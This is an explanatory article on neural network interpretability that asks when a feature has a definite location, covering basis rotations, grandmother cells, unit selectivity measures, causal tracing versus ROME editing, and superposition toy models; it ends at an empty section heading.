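# Comparing internal representations across neural networks: when is a feature's location well defined?

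## What does it mean for a feature to have a location?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They often report where a network represents something, such as roundness in a certain unit, the harmfulness of a request along a certain direction, or grammar in the early layers. Researchers who compare two networks then ask whether the second one represents the same thing, and where. These claims about location are hard to make precise, because a network's internal numbers can change a great deal while its outputs stay exactly the same.

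### Units, activation vectors and directions

A network consists of layers that run one after another, each taking in a list of numbers and putting out another. Each entry in a layer's output is a unit, also called a neuron, and the whole list for one input is the layer's activation vector. For example, a network that sorts objects might have a layer with only two units. The first is 1 if the object is red and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the object is round and 0 otherwise. A red brick then gives the activation vector (1, 0), a white ball (0, 1) and a red ball (1, 1). Real layers are much wider. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines language models in which the corresponding vector has between 3,584 and 5,120 entries.

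Each activation vector of the small layer has two numbers, so it is a point in a plane with one axis per unit. For a layer of 4,096 units, it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units, written as a vector. To read an activation vector h along a direction w, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the products. For the small layer, this is w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. Reading along (1, 0) gives redness, and reading along (0.5, 0.5) gives the average of redness and roundness.

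A basis is a set of directions just large enough to describe every vector in the space. The unit axes are one basis for the plane, and any two directions that do not lie on the same line are another. Every layer has the unit basis by default, since its numbers have to be in some order, but that alone does not make it the right basis for describing what the layer represents.

### What "feature" can mean

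Researchers use the word "feature" in at least three ways. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a feature is a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. Redness is such a feature, whichever network processes the picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) broaden this geometric definition to include any subspace of the representation, and treat whether the subspace means anything as a separate, empirical question.

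The third use treats a feature as a variable in a program. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares a trained network to a compiled program that has lost its variable names. The network's parameters correspond to the program's instructions, its activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable or memory location. A variable's meaning depends on how other operations in the program use it.

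These uses can conflict even in the two-unit layer. Suppose the next layer gives the first unit a weight of zero. Redness is still a property of the input and can still be read perfectly from the direction (1, 0), but nothing downstream depends on it, so it is not a variable that the network uses. Joshi and colleagues would still count it as a feature, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) would not, because their definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* requires a geometric structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. The first use is the most convenient for comparing networks, because a property of the input doesn't belong to any particular network. The feature is then the property, and its location is the unit or direction that carries it.

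### Four kinds of location

A feature's location can be a unit, a direction, a subspace or a layer. A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a few directions, such as a plane inside a larger space. Some properties seem to need a subspace with more than one direction. Hue, for example, runs in a circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, and a circle does not fit on a line.

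A layer is the coarsest kind of location, and even at this level a feature's location can be vague. Tsatsos trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take an activation vector as input, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. He did this eight times, holding out different prompts each time, and used a fixed rule to choose the layer that best separated the two kinds of request. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the chosen layer was between 17 and 19 in seven rounds and 27 in the other. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 12 to 23. The best layer evidently depended a good deal on the sample of prompts.

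A feature may also have more than one location, because the same information can be present in many components. Barez and colleagues discuss a direction that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing requests, and they warn that finding this direction does not show that the model has no other representation of refusal.

### Local and distributed codes

The oldest version of the problem concerns single units. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) distinguished local from distributed representations. A local representation gives each entity its own unit, while a distributed one represents each entity as a pattern of activity over many units, each of which helps represent many entities. In a distributed representation, they argued, it is "impossible to point to a particular place" where the network stores a given memory, because every connection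 helps store many memories.

They illustrated this with a small simulation. The network had 30 units for letters in particular positions, 20 units in the middle and 30 units for elements of meaning, and it learned to produce the right meaning for each of 20 words. Each middle unit helped represent many words. After long training, the network was right 99.9% of the time. Deleting a middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, whereas it would have eliminated one word entirely if that word had been represented by that unit alone. In 10,000 tests with a middle unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of some other word.

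Hinton and colleagues argued that such a code is efficient, and called the scheme coarse coding. Suppose the units have to encode the position of a point in a k-dimensional space. A local code divides the space into small separate zones with one unit each, and its accuracy grows only with the kth root of the number of units. In coarse coding, the zones are large and overlap, so a point activates many units at once. The code changes whenever the point crosses the edge of a zone, and a point moving along a line crosses more edges when the zones are larger. For n zones of radius r, the accuracy is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹, so in six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. The scheme breaks down when many points are present at once. The same condition comes up in modern work on superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has units.

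Their chapter still gave location a role. They expected different modules to handle different kinds of information, with distributed patterns inside each module, and summed this up as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A feature can therefore have a definite location at the level of a layer even when it can't be assigned to a particular unit.

In the same year, Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) showed that networks can learn distributed codes. According to Barez and colleagues, individual neurons in that work encoded interpretable features of the concepts, so the concepts were distributed across neurons but their features were not. In 1991, Elman used principal component analysis to study the internal states of a network that read sentences. This method finds the directions along which the data vary most, whether or not they align with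 the unit axes.

Whether a code is local therefore depends on what is being located. In the red-and-round layer, a red ball activates both units and each unit helps represent many objects, so the code is distributed with respect to objects but local with respect to the two features. Olah makes a similar point about word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. He would still call an embedding distributed even if it were rotated so that number, gender and size each had an axis. With respect to features, a local code has one unit per feature, while in a distributed code each feature uses many units and each unit helps represent many features.

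### One function, three sets of coordinates

Suppose the next layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. It computes a single score, 3 × red + 2 × round, so its weights on the two units are (3, 2). Two altered copies of this network give every object the same score as the original does.

Copy 1 swaps the units and rescales them. Its first unit carries 2 × round and its second carries 3 × red. If the next layer's weights are (1, 1), the score stays the same.

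Copy 2 rotates every activation vector by 45 degrees. Its first unit carries (red − round)/√2 and its second carries (red + round)/√2. The weights that restore the score are 1/√2 and 5/√2, or about 0.71 and 3.54.

| Object | Original | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Score in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red brick | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (0.71, 0.71) | 3 |
| White ball | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 2 |
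| Red ball | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (0, 1.41) | 5 |

Copy 1 still has a unit for red, now the second one, but copy 2 has none. Its second unit has the same value for a red brick as for a white ball, and its first is zero both for a red ball and for an object that is neither red nor round. The direction (0.71, 0.71) in copy 2 still gives redness exactly.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how to change the axes of word embeddings without changing what the model computes. If we multiply the embedding vectors h by any invertible matrix M and replace the weights W that follow with WM⁻¹, the output stays the same, since (WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh. This works because the next layer only multiplies by a matrix. An operation that treated each unit separately would give the layer a privileged basis, and changing the axes could then change the output.

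M need not be a rotation. Suppose the first unit carries red + round, the second carries round alone, and the next layer's weights are (3, −1). The scores are again 3, 2 and 5. But making an object red now moves the activation vector along (1, 0), while reading redness means subtracting the second unit from the first, which corresponds to the direction (1, −1). "The direction for red" could therefore refer to either the direction for writing red or the one for reading it. The vectors for red and round, which were at right angles, are now 45 degrees apart.

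A feature's location is definite only relative to the transformations we agree to ignore. If we ignore swaps and rescalings, we can still say that red has its own unit, which is true of the original and copy 1 but false of copy 2, though the unit's number no longer matters. If we ignore rotations, we can no longer refer to individual units, but we can keep the angle between red and round. If we allow every invertible matrix, we lose the angle too, and can say only that red can be read separately from round somewhere in this layer. Joshi and colleagues explain, in statistical terms, that evidence often picks out an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available observations and experiments cannot tell apart. A claim is identifiable up to that class if the evidence settles which class is right but not which member.

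The matrices give no reason to call red a feature and "red plus round" a mixture, rather than the reverse. Elhage and colleagues note that "cat" and "car" seem like features while "cat + car" seems like a blend, and that it is surprisingly hard to say why. If a feature is any function of the input, the blend qualifies. If a feature has to be a property that people understand, red is favoured over the blend, but the definition also excludes anything a protein-folding network might have discovered that nobody has yet named. They lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. Under any of these definitions, the list of features comes from something other than the layer's matrix algebra, and we need that list before we can ask where a feature is located.

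### Within one network, and between two

Two questions tend to run together here. Is the feature's location definite within one network? And does it have a definite counterpart in another?

Even within a single trained network, where the weights are fixed, the inputs may not determine a feature's location. Suppose a researcher tests the original network only on red balls and white bricks. Redness and roundness then always occur together, so any pair of weights that adds up to 1 reads off redness without error, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Joshi and colleagues give sentiment and topic as a realistic example. Unless one varies without the other somewhere in the data, no analysis of that data can assign them separate locations.

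The second question can have a clear answer when the first does not. For example, every unit in an exact duplicate of a network has an obvious counterpart, even if nobody knows what any of the units mean. The reverse is also possible. Red has a definite direction in both the original and copy 2, but no unit of copy 2 corresponds to the original's unit for red, and finding the matching direction requires knowing the rotation. According to Barez and colleagues, this problem can also arise within a single training run, because a network's representations at two checkpoints (snapshots saved at different times) may occupy different bases, so a feature found in one has "no automatic counterpart" in the other.

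Much practical work depends on the answers. An auditor with a probe for harmful requests would like to use it on the next version of a model without retraining it. This fails in the toy case, where the original's reader for red, (1, 0), gives zero in copy 2 for both a red ball and a white brick. Probes can transfer better between real models. Tsatsos took probes from four base models and applied them unchanged to two descendants of each. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC (the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one) changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set. He suggests that some of the rotation goes into directions along which the prompts barely vary. The toy case has only two dimensions, so the direction for red can only turn toward the one for roundness, along which the objects do vary. *Represented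 but misread* (2026) reports that probes lose little when moved from base models to their post-trained versions at the words of a text, but transfer less well at the position where the answer forms. The same issue arises when checking what fine-tuning changed. Comparing the first unit of the original with the first unit of copy 2 would suggest that the network had lost its representation of red, even though its function had not changed. Barez and colleagues warn that drifting features can produce false positives of this kind. Models of different architectures, which *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses, may not even have the same number of units.

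## Does a single unit stand for a single concept?

A unit is the most precise location anyone can give for a feature. In the red-and-round layer, the first unit stands for redness because we set it up that way. In a trained network, a researcher has to work out from a unit's behaviour whether it stands for one concept, several or none. Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain cells, and much of the argument about artificial units started in their field.

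### The grandmother cell

The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students. In the version that Zimmer (2009) retells, a surgeon removes every brain cell that stands for a patient's overbearing mother. The patient still remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday, but stares blankly when asked who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Most neuroscientists came to regard such cells as fiction. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, the popular press revived the idea after researchers found single neurons in people that responded to different pictures of one person and to that person's written name. One became known as the "Jennifer Aniston cell".

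The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thinks his colleagues gave up too soon on the idea that a single neuron can stand for a single concept. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he defends a narrower claim than critics usually attack. On his view, a single neuron codes for a familiar category, such as a well-known person, an object or a word, but the brain doesn't need a neuron for every stranger's face. A category's neuron may also respond weakly to similar things, and recognition happens when it fires past a threshold.

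Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, bases part of his case on artificial networks that he and his colleagues trained as models of short-term memory. Networks that had to recall one item at a time learned distributed codes, while networks that had to recall whole sequences learned local ones. He explains the difference by the "superposition catastrophe". When each word is a pattern over many units, adding several patterns together can produce a blend that fits more than one set of words. The University of Bristol gives the example of a network with one unit each for RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY, which can hold all three at once without ambiguity. Hinton and colleagues had noted the same weakness in coarse coding.

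In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland replied to an earlier version of Bowers's case. They objected, among other things, that nobody can establish that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on everything. In a typical study, one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to another, but it might also have responded to faces the experimenters didn't show. Researchers can at most estimate how sparse the responses are. Plaut and McClelland cite an estimate that a familiar object activates about two in every thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which has about a billion neurons. That makes two million neurons per object, and the researchers who made the estimate concluded that each neuron may respond to 50 to 150 different objects.

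Plaut and McClelland also ask what counts as "one thing", and whether a person has a cell for a particular tulip in a vase or for the piece of toast they ate one morning. The person met that piece of toast only once, so recognising it must draw on experience with other toast. A single cell for toast in general can't register the differences between slices, some of which will matter in some situations. If every remembered slice has its own cell, recognising a new slice draws on many cells at once, so the code is no longer local. Bowers answers that a person needs a cell for a particular tulip only if they can tell it apart from other tulips. Otherwise one cell for tulips is enough, and the cells active at other levels of the visual system can account for how vividly this tulip appears.

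This deals with the objection that the brain would run out of cells. It doesn't settle how finely to divide the world into categories, and until someone decides that, "the cell for tulips" has no definite meaning. The testing problem is smaller in artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit's response to every image in a large dataset.

### Single units against random directions

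Suppose a unit in an image classifier responds most strongly to pictures of lamps. This would be less interesting if a random direction in the same layer picked out a concept equally well. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made this comparison in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using images that the network had not seen in training. They selected the images that gave a unit its highest values, then did the same for random directions v, ranking the images by v·h instead of by one entry of the activation vector h.

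Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the unit axes are no better than a random basis for inspecting what a layer represents, though they judged the images by eye and gave no score. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated one unit shared a round stroke in the lower part of the digit, and the images with the highest activation along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Images also seemed to share features along both units and random directions in AlexNet, a classifier trained on over a million photographs in 1,000 categories (the ImageNet dataset).

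Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a count instead. They assembled a dataset of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The units they studied are filters that a network applies at every position in an image, so each unit's output is a map of where it responds. For each unit, they found the threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, and marked the regions above that threshold. They then compared these regions with the labelled regions for each concept:

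IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

A unit counted as a detector if its intersection over union (IoU) with some concept exceeded 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

They applied this to a layer of 256 units in a version of AlexNet that classified scenes, and then rotated the layer at random. The next layer can compensate for the rotation, as with copy 2 of the toy network, so the function stays the same. The score fell by 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if most directions carried interpretable concepts. Smaller rotations lowered it by less. A longer paper on the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both of the networks it tested. For most concepts, the best single unit also matched the concept better than the best combination of units after a random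 rotation.

Both results can hold because one test checks whether a handful of top images have something in common, while the other checks whether a unit matches a labelled concept across a whole dataset. The first is easier to pass by chance. In copy 2, the second unit carries (red + round)/√2. Its value is highest for red balls, so its top images would look coherent, but it detects red poorly. If red bricks, red balls, white bricks and white balls are equally common, its top images include only half of the red objects, so its IoU with red is 0.5, whereas the original unit for red scores 1.

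The result also depends on the labels. Copy 2's second unit would match "red ball" exactly, but the match would not count if the list contained only "red" and "round". The rotated layer contains the same information as before, so the 80% drop is a loss of alignment with the categories that people had labelled.

The rotated network computes the same function, so something about how networks are built or trained must make concepts line up with units. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) traces this alignment to the activation function, a nonlinear step that most networks apply to each unit separately. Bird designed activation functions that act along other axes and used them in small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. He swept a narrow cone through the activation space and counted the activation vectors inside it. In his main example, the vectors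 clustered around the new axes after training, and across his tests he found no alignment with the unit axes when the activation function acted along other axes. He used only digits and small pictures, and he notes that this kind of clustering suggests a local code but doesn't establish one.

### Selective units can miss most of a concept

A unit can match a concept well enough to be labelled with it and still detect it poorly. An intersection over union (IoU) of 0.04 is a low threshold, since the unit's regions and the concept's regions then overlap in only 4% of the total area they cover. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin, Bowers and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of selectivity on AlexNet, using 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

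One measure is precision, the share of the 60 images that activate a unit most that show the same thing. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 75%, and one "lamp detector" reached 84%. But each category had about 720 correctly classified photographs on average, so even if all 60 images showed lamps, they would make up only about a twelfth of a typical category.

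Another measure, the class selectivity index, compares a unit's mean activation for the category that activates it most on average (μ₁) with its mean activation for everything else (μ₂). The index is (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂). Suppose a unit has the value 1 for 10% of lamps and for 1% of everything else, and the value 0 otherwise. Its index is high, at 0.09/0.11 or about 0.82, even though the unit does not respond to 90% of lamps. With 1,000 categories of equal size, about 99% of the images that activate it show something other than a lamp.

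Gale and colleagues found that both measures gave misleadingly high estimates for AlexNet's units. The most selective units missed many members of their category, responded to many images from other categories, or both. All were far less selective than the units in Bowers's memory networks, some of which responded more strongly to every member of a category than to any non-member. They found similar results for units in two other networks that earlier researchers had described as object detectors. They recommend measures from signal detection, such as informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The lamp unit above would score 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. However, a unit that is bad at detecting lamps could still be very good at detecting something outside the 1,000 categories, such as a conical shape.

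### Units with several meanings

Some units don't seem to detect a single concept. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes polysemanticity as the tendency of neurons to respond to multiple, seemingly unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) gives an example from vision, using optimisation to generate images that strongly activate a chosen unit. For one unit in a late layer of an image classifier, the result was a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub. For units like this, the same hybrid often appeared wherever the optimisation started. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues report in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation for such units is that networks spread features over several units, which lets a layer represent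 more features than it has units.

Plaut and McClelland distinguish sparsity, the fraction of neurons that respond to a given thing, from perplexity, the degree to which one neuron responds to unrelated things. A very sparse code can still have high perplexity. In rodents, for example, the same neuron can respond to quite different places in two very similar environments. So a unit that is rarely active doesn't necessarily stand for a single concept.

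### Does the network use the unit?

None of these measures involves the rest of the network, so a unit can score well on all of them even if nothing downstream depends on it.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than others. They trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and ImageNet, set one unit at a time to zero, and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity index and the resulting drop in performance was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that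 methods that study highly selective units may be misleading.

There are two reasons to read this result narrowly. The study measured selectivity for whole classes, such as dogs, and not for features such as fur, a limitation noted in the paper. It also measured damage over all classes together. If deleting a unit destroyed a network's ability to recognise one of 1,000 classes, overall accuracy would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) looked at classes separately and found that deleting a single unit barely affected overall accuracy but significantly reduced accuracy on particular classes.

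Redundancy also makes deletion results harder to interpret, because other units may carry the same information as the deleted one. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews a study that got the same result as Morcos and colleagues for single deletions, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when the researchers deleted many units together. Another study in the review found that deleting units selective for linguistic features did more harm than deleting less selective ones. The review also warns that a deletion shows only how a network performs without a unit it had throughout training, whereas a network that never had the unit might have learned to do without it.

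### Finding a fact and changing it

Layers raise a similar problem. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether knowing where a language model stores a fact helps in changing it. They worked with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and located facts by a method called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal activation vectors.
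2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved vectors for a few neighbouring layers. The more of the lost probability returns, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

They then edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. ROME's developers had picked layer 6 of GPT-J based on average tracing results. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact.

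Hase and colleagues found that, for 652 facts GPT-J knew, tracing results said little about where an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. One reason is that little variance was left to explain, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. That success rate is itself surprising, because it means ROME could rewrite facts at layers where tracing had found little sign of them. They also tried tasks that resemble tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact or forcing the correct answer from a noisy prompt. Across all the tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variance beyond what the choice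 of layer explained.

They suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that builds up in others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The same can happen in the toy network, whose score is 3 × red + 2 × round. If we set the unit for round to 1.5 on a white brick, the score becomes 3, the same as for a red brick. The unit for round carries no information about redness, but changing it can imitate the effect of redness. Causal tracing looks for where information is while the network runs normally, which can differ from where an edit would be effective.

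### What a claim about a unit has to show

AlexNet dates from 2012 and GPT-J from 2021, and Hase and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not hold for larger models. The correlations above come from these older models, so they don't establish how often units in current language models stand for single concepts, but the distinctions still apply.

To support the claim that unit u represents concept c, a researcher needs to show selectivity, coverage and an effect. Selectivity means that c is usually present when u is active, even when the test inputs include many things that resemble c. Coverage means that u is usually active when c is present, across the whole range of c and not only in the few images that activate u most. To show an effect, changing u should change what the network does with c more than changing a comparable unit or a random direction would. It is safest to set u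 to values it takes in normal operation, unlike the value of 1.5 in the toy example, which the unit for round never takes.

In the original toy network, the first unit passes all three tests for red. No unit in copy 2 does, although copy 2 gives every object the same score as the original does. When a unit u passes the tests for a concept c, the evidence supports saying that c is in u, but not that c is only in u.

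## How can a network hold more features than it has units?

Elhage and colleagues propose superposition as an explanation for polysemantic units. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units. We can undo the rotation in copy 2 of the toy network to give each feature its own unit again, but no choice of axes can give three features a unit each in a layer of two.

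Let z₁, …, zₙ be the values of n features for some input, with zero for a feature that is absent. The layer has m units, and m is smaller than n. Each feature i adds its value times its own direction aᵢ to the activation vector:

y = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ = Az

The columns of the matrix A are the directions. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so with more than m features some directions must overlap, and many different lists z give the same y. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore call this superposition only if a single function of y, the decoder, can also estimate each feature's value to within a stated error.

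### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions of length 1 can be placed 120 degrees apart in a plane: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with the value 1, reading y along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, since the other features are absent. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) activation function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the readings into 1, 0 and 0, which are the features' correct values.

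If the first two features both have the value 1, y is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU sets the third reading to 0, which leaves the first two features active, but at half their values. If all three features have the value 1, their directions cancel and y is (0, 0), the same as when none is active.

A better decoder can correct the halved values. Each reading equals 1.5zᵢ − 0.5(z₁ + z₂ + z₃), so we can subtract the smallest reading from all three and divide by 1.5. With two active features, this gives 1, 1 and 0. The method works whenever no value is negative and at least one is zero. But no decoder can distinguish three equally active features from none, because both cases produce the same activation vector. So the number of features a layer can hold depends on which features occur together and on what we allow the decoder to do.

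### Why rare features can share

Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, with two features in a single unit and y = z₁ − z₂. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and has the value 1 when present. ReLU(y) recovers z₁ and ReLU(−y) recovers z₂, unless both features are present and cancel. The decoder then misses both, which happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². If the unit carried only z₁ and the decoder always output 0 for z₂, the error would be p. Sharing the unit therefore reduces the error for any p below one half, and makes it 50 times smaller at p = 0.01. This requires the ReLU, because a linear decoder can explain at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

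Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it:

y = Az, z′ = ReLU(Aᵀy + b)

Here Aᵀy gives the dot product of y with each feature's direction, and b is a list of learned constants. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by a fixed number, its importance.

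In one experiment, a network had to pass 20 features through 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always present, the network represented the five most important ones in a dimension each and did not represent the rest. As the features became rarer, it also represented less important ones, at first in opposite pairs like z₁ − z₂. When they were very rare, even the most important features shared dimensions. A version without the final ReLU represented only the top five at every level of sparsity, because any overlap adds to the error in a linear network. With a ReLU, negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets it to zero.

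They also put two features through one dimension, varying how rare both were and how important the second one was. As these settings changed, the network switched sharply between dropping the second feature, giving it the whole dimension and storing the two in opposite directions. In comments published with the paper, researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reported replicating several of the experiments. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias b, and found another outcome in which two common and important features can end up in nearly the same direction, so the network confuses them. Redwood found that the boundaries between outcomes looked quite different with other activation functions, so the exact thresholds probably don't carry over to larger networks.

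*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same trade-off as dividing up a budget. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it gets:

capacity of feature i = ‖aᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ)²

The capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, and 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 for each feature in the triangle. The total can't exceed m, and the triangle's three features use up exactly two dimensions. That paper studies a simpler toy model. According to Shi and colleagues, sharing is optimal in that model only if the features' kurtosis, E[z⁴]/E[z²]², is above 3. A feature that is 1 or −1 (equally often) with total probability p, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it would have to be present less than a third of the time for sharing to be optimal.

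### From dimensions to units

The narrow layer in these experiments has no activation function and so no privileged basis, so a feature's dedicated dimension may not match a unit. To study units, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the narrow layer too. They used ten features of decreasing importance and five units. When the features were present at least half the time, each unit represented a single feature. When they were present between about 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features kept their own units, and the next three shared the other two. When they were present 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, so each unit helped represent four features.

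Networks can also compute with features that share units. Computing the absolute value of a number with ReLUs takes two units, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 units would normally handle 20 numbers. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 units on lists of 100 numbers, most of them zero, and it learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 of them.

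When the numbers were only moderately rare, many units in this network had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Nearly all the inputs that activated such a unit most strongly would contain its main feature, while weaker activations would come from a mix of features. The unit would therefore seem to detect only its main feature if you looked just at its top inputs.

### Superposition and its rivals in trained models

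In the toy experiments, the researchers chose the features in advance. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained model, so the evidence there is less direct. Elhage and colleagues note that in InceptionV1, an image classifier, a larger share of units is polysemantic in later layers. This fits their account if the features in those layers are more specific and therefore rarer.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for features in the early layers of the language model Pythia 1B. It used 21 compound expressions, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each expression, it found many units that distinguished it almost perfectly from other word pairs containing one of its words. The paper described these units as massively polysemantic and concluded that the model represents such expressions through combinations of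 them. According to the paper, this was probably the first example of superposition across units in a real language model.

Shi and colleagues also review evidence from model size. In a toy model with strong superposition, the loss falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the layer's width. In open-weight language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. However, the analysis counted each token (a word or piece of a word) as one feature and examined only the final step that turns activation vectors into predictions. It didn't measure the intermediate layers, where researchers usually look for features.

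Polysemantic units alone are weak evidence, because they can arise in other ways. A rotation is enough, as in copy 2.

Chance is another possible cause, because networks start from random weights and a unit may happen to favour several features from the outset. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues describe, studied networks with at least as many units as features. They found that noise, or a training penalty that encourages sparse activity, can preserve these accidental groupings. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises their mathematical result that a constant fraction of the collisions between features at initialisation can end in polysemantic units, even when there are more units than features. Such collisions happen easily. If 100 features were each assigned to one of 100 units at random, only about 37 would have a unit to themselves.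 With 1,000 units, about 9 of the features would still share.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) suggests that some units only appear to have several meanings, because the inputs that activate them contain the same word. For example, a unit that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may be responding to the word rather than to two concepts.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much superposition, rotation and the other causes each contribute to polysemantic units in a trained model. A decoder that accurately recovered more than m features from a layer of m units would be much stronger evidence of superposition.

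### Recovering features from known directions

Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, studies when such a decoder can exist. Suppose we know A, and at most k of the n features are active for any input. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that, if the entries of A are random draws from a normal distribution, a number of units proportional to k ln(n/k) is enough, with high probability, to recover z exactly. For 10,000 features with 10 active at a time, k ln(n/k) is about 69.

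The matrix A doesn't have to be random, but it must roughly preserve the distances between sparse lists of features. Otherwise two different lists could give nearly the same y. The triangle fails this condition if all three features can be active together, since (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) then give the same vector.

The result also assumes a powerful decoder. Basis pursuit, for example, picks the list z whose absolute values have the smallest sum among all lists that satisfy y = Az. Shi and colleagues contrast this with a single linear map, which needs the number of units to grow almost as fast as the square of k.

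A network layer can't carry out such a search in one step, so Elhage and colleagues use compressed sensing only to put an upper limit on superposition in their toy model. If each feature is active a fraction p of the time, k is about pn, and the limit on n is proportional to m/(p ln(1/p)). Ignoring the constant factor, this allows about 22 features per unit when p is 1%, and about 145 when p is 0.1%. At a fixed p, doubling the number of units only doubles the limit.

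In a trained network A is unknown, so researchers have to estimate the directions as well as the features, often with sparse autoencoders.

### What superposition does to a mapping

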